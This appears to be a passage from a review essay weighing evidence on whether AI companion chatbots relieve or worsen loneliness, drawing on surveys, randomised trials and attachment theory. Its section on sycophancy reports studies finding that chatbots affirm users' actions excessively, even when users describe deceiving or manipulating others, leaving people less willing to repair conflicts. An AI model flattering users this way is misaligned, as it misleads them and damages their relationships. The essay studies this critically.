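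Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* makes the stronger claim that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. The survey measured everything only once, so it cannot show that opening up was the cause. Unhappy people may instead be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and have more painful things to tell it. The donated chats make this explanation plausible. Among the most revealing conversations, 60.8 percent concerned emotional distress and 18 percent suicidal thoughts, which are rarely caused by telling a chatbot about them. Three of the six questions about well-being also concerned loneliness, social support and belonging, so people who turned to a chatbot because they lacked company would score low however much it helped them.

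Zhang and colleagues found that among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, intensive chatbot use went with higher well-being, although Stanford reports that it went with poor well-being. These people did have lower well-being in general, but the link between intensive use and higher well-being was stronger for them than for people with many confidants (0.36 points for people one standard deviation below the average number of confidants, against 0.14 for people one above). Zhang and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of human relationships. It fits equally well with the idea that chatbots help isolated people most, and only an experiment or repeated measurements could help to decide between the two explanations.

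*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports repeated measurements of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier afterward. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt. Loneliness therefore probably leads people to chatbots, whether or not chatbots also make them lonelier.

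### Relief for an evening and loneliness over a month

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of using a chatbot from the traits of people who choose to use one. Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on loneliness. According to Smith and colleagues, people who talked for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-3 felt less lonely afterwards, by about as much as people who chatted online with a human. Watching videos or doing nothing helped less. In another study, people talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell after every session, and most after the first. The researchers also found that feeling heard did much to explain the relief, as Reis and Shaver would expect.

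The marketing scholar Erik Hermann told Stanford Social Innovation Review that this was the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". "Momentary" is accurate, because a fall in loneliness between the start and end of a conversation does not show that someone is less lonely the next morning.

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues lasted long enough to test this, but it had a different purpose. It compared text with voice and assigned people to talk to ChatGPT about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. In the revised version, the topic had no significant effect. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever version of the chatbot they had, but this result has the same weakness as the Character.AI survey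 because participants chose how much to use it. Smith and colleagues also note that participants were socialising less by the end. Since every group used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether they would have socialised less anyway.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial was due to run in January and February 2026, according to its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. The people assigned to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the others, and reported more depressed feelings. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, says there were 12,365 participants and that the AI group ate more meals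 alone and spent less time with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

This is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can leave people worse off. How much worse is less clear, because a trial of this size can detect very small changes. One conversation a day is unlikely to take much time away from seeing friends. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations might sometimes prolong rumination, "leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out, call somebody". If so, the harm may come more from thinking about one's troubles every day than from talking to a machine about them. A third group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would have helped to separate these two causes. The participants had also agreed to have these conversations for a study, and people who turn to a chatbot when they want to may respond differently.

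Osmonbekov also writes that people thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human. The trial did not assign anyone to talk to a human, so it cannot support that comparison.

A smaller trial at the University of British Columbia did compare a chatbot with a human partner. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how 296 first-semester students each did one daily activity for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with an AI friend called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), the thesis version of the study, explains that the researchers based Sam's supportive behaviour on principles from relationship science.

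Over the two weeks, only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although it improved students' mood more than the journal and expressed more empathy than the human partners. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Reis and Shaver's model, in which the more responsive partner should have helped more. The model could still hold if students felt less cared for by Sam than its words implied, or if loneliness depends on more than intimacy.

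Students were more likely to offer support in return to a person than to Sam. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks this may explain the result, since people who can give support as well as receive it feel that they matter. The same prediction follows from Smith and colleagues' argument about giving. But the human partner, another first-year at the same university, also differed from Sam in other ways. That student was new too, was probably lonely, knew the same lecture halls, and might have become a friend. To test Li's explanation, researchers could pair students with a peer who only listens or with one who also asks for help, and tell all the students that they will never meet their partner.

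The results don't show that Sam did any harm, and they don't cover people with few chances to meet anyone. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions might be more valuable to isolated older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but a pilot is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found no significant overall effect, but its trial had only 183 participants and could easily have missed a small one.

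Together, the trials suggest that a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a few hours without reducing it in the long run. They also suggest that how much people enjoy a conversation with AI is a poor guide to its longer-term effects.

### Agreement without friction

Ruth sometimes disagrees with Dana. If Dana says she has been ignoring emails from the colleague who got the promotion, Ruth may tell her that this is unfair. Reis and Shaver's idea of validation allows for this, since a friend can value Dana while thinking she has behaved badly.

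Chatbots often fail to make that distinction. AI researchers call a model's tendency to affirm or flatter users excessively "sycophancy". Kwok and colleagues found that every model they tested agreed with users more than human supporters did. Smith and colleagues note that chatbots may affirm users even on taboo subjects, and worry that people who get used to such a partner will find it harder to negotiate with humans, who have wishes of their own. Their example is a study of online comments in which men who used Replika as a girlfriend wrote about wanting her to be both confident and subservient. The comments are evidence of what some users want, but they don't show whether those users come to expect it of women.

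In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested whether sycophantic language models affect how people treat each other. They found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments that included live conversations about participants' real conflicts, a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

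A chatbot can therefore make Dana feel validated while making her less likely to answer her colleague's emails. Intimacy research seldom had to consider this, because a human listener usually has reasons to be careful. Ruth may have to hear about the feud for months, and she may know the colleague. But friends take sides too, and Cheng and colleagues compared the models with people advising strangers. A loyal friend might have been nearly as quick as a chatbot to say that Dana was right. The experiments also measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not whether they later apologised.

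Chatbots' sycophancy is a weaker reason to think they can't be close partners than their lack of needs, because developers can train a model to disagree more. Such a model might tell Dana that she has been unfair to her colleague. But if she then snapped at the model, she wouldn't have to make it up to the model, so she would get no practice at making amends.

### Whether the bond is an attachment

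People can become very upset when they lose a chatbot. In 2023 the company behind Replika temporarily removed erotic role-play, and many users felt their companions had become unrecognisable. Smith and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit posts in which negative emotions rose after the change and stayed higher for almost a month. When another company closed its companion app, Soulmate, some users compared the loss to a death.

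Such reactions lead some researchers to apply attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain the bond between young children and their caregivers. Psychologists later extended it to adult couples. They commonly look for four signs of attachment. A person tries to stay near the other, turns to the other for comfort when distressed (a safe haven), feels more confident exploring the world because the other is there (a secure base), and is distressed by separation.

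Attachment theory may suit chatbots better than interdependence theory does, because it does not require both sides to need the same things. A child depends on a parent for comfort without having to comfort the parent. A chatbot is always near, and many users turn to it when they are upset. The Replika user who "blossomed" after meeting it and had begun doing things that once seemed frightening could be describing a secure base. Users' reactions to the changes at Replika and Soulmate resemble distress at separation.

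Resemblance is weak evidence of attachment, though. People also grieve when a favourite series ends or a game closes, and those who post about it are likely to be the most upset. Bowlby's theory concerns a bond with a particular individual whom no one else can easily replace. Study Bot's high attachment scores after a single conversation therefore probably reflect something milder, such as liking or a readiness to rely on chatbots in general.

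How people behave under stress would be stronger evidence. If Dana were attached to a particular chatbot, she should seek it out when she is frightened, even when another good source of comfort is available, and it should calm her more than an equally skilful chatbot she has never used. If the replacement calmed her just as well, she would be relying on a service rather than attached to that particular chatbot. Testing whether the chatbot serves as a secure base would take longer, because researchers would have to see whether having it made her more willing to take risks elsewhere, such as applying for another job.

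Surveys and forum posts so far show that some people rely heavily on chatbots and suffer when they lose them, but not that they are addicted or attached in Bowlby's sense. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of 123 Replika users in which those with a better relationship with Replika also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. But missing someone is a normal part of any close relationship, and a questionnaire designed for drug or gambling addiction could wrongly count it as withdrawal. Heavy use does not establish addiction, since a lonely person may talk to a chatbot for three hours to fill the evening. The case for addiction would be stronger if people repeatedly tried and failed to cut down, and kept going even though they were losing sleep, work or friends.
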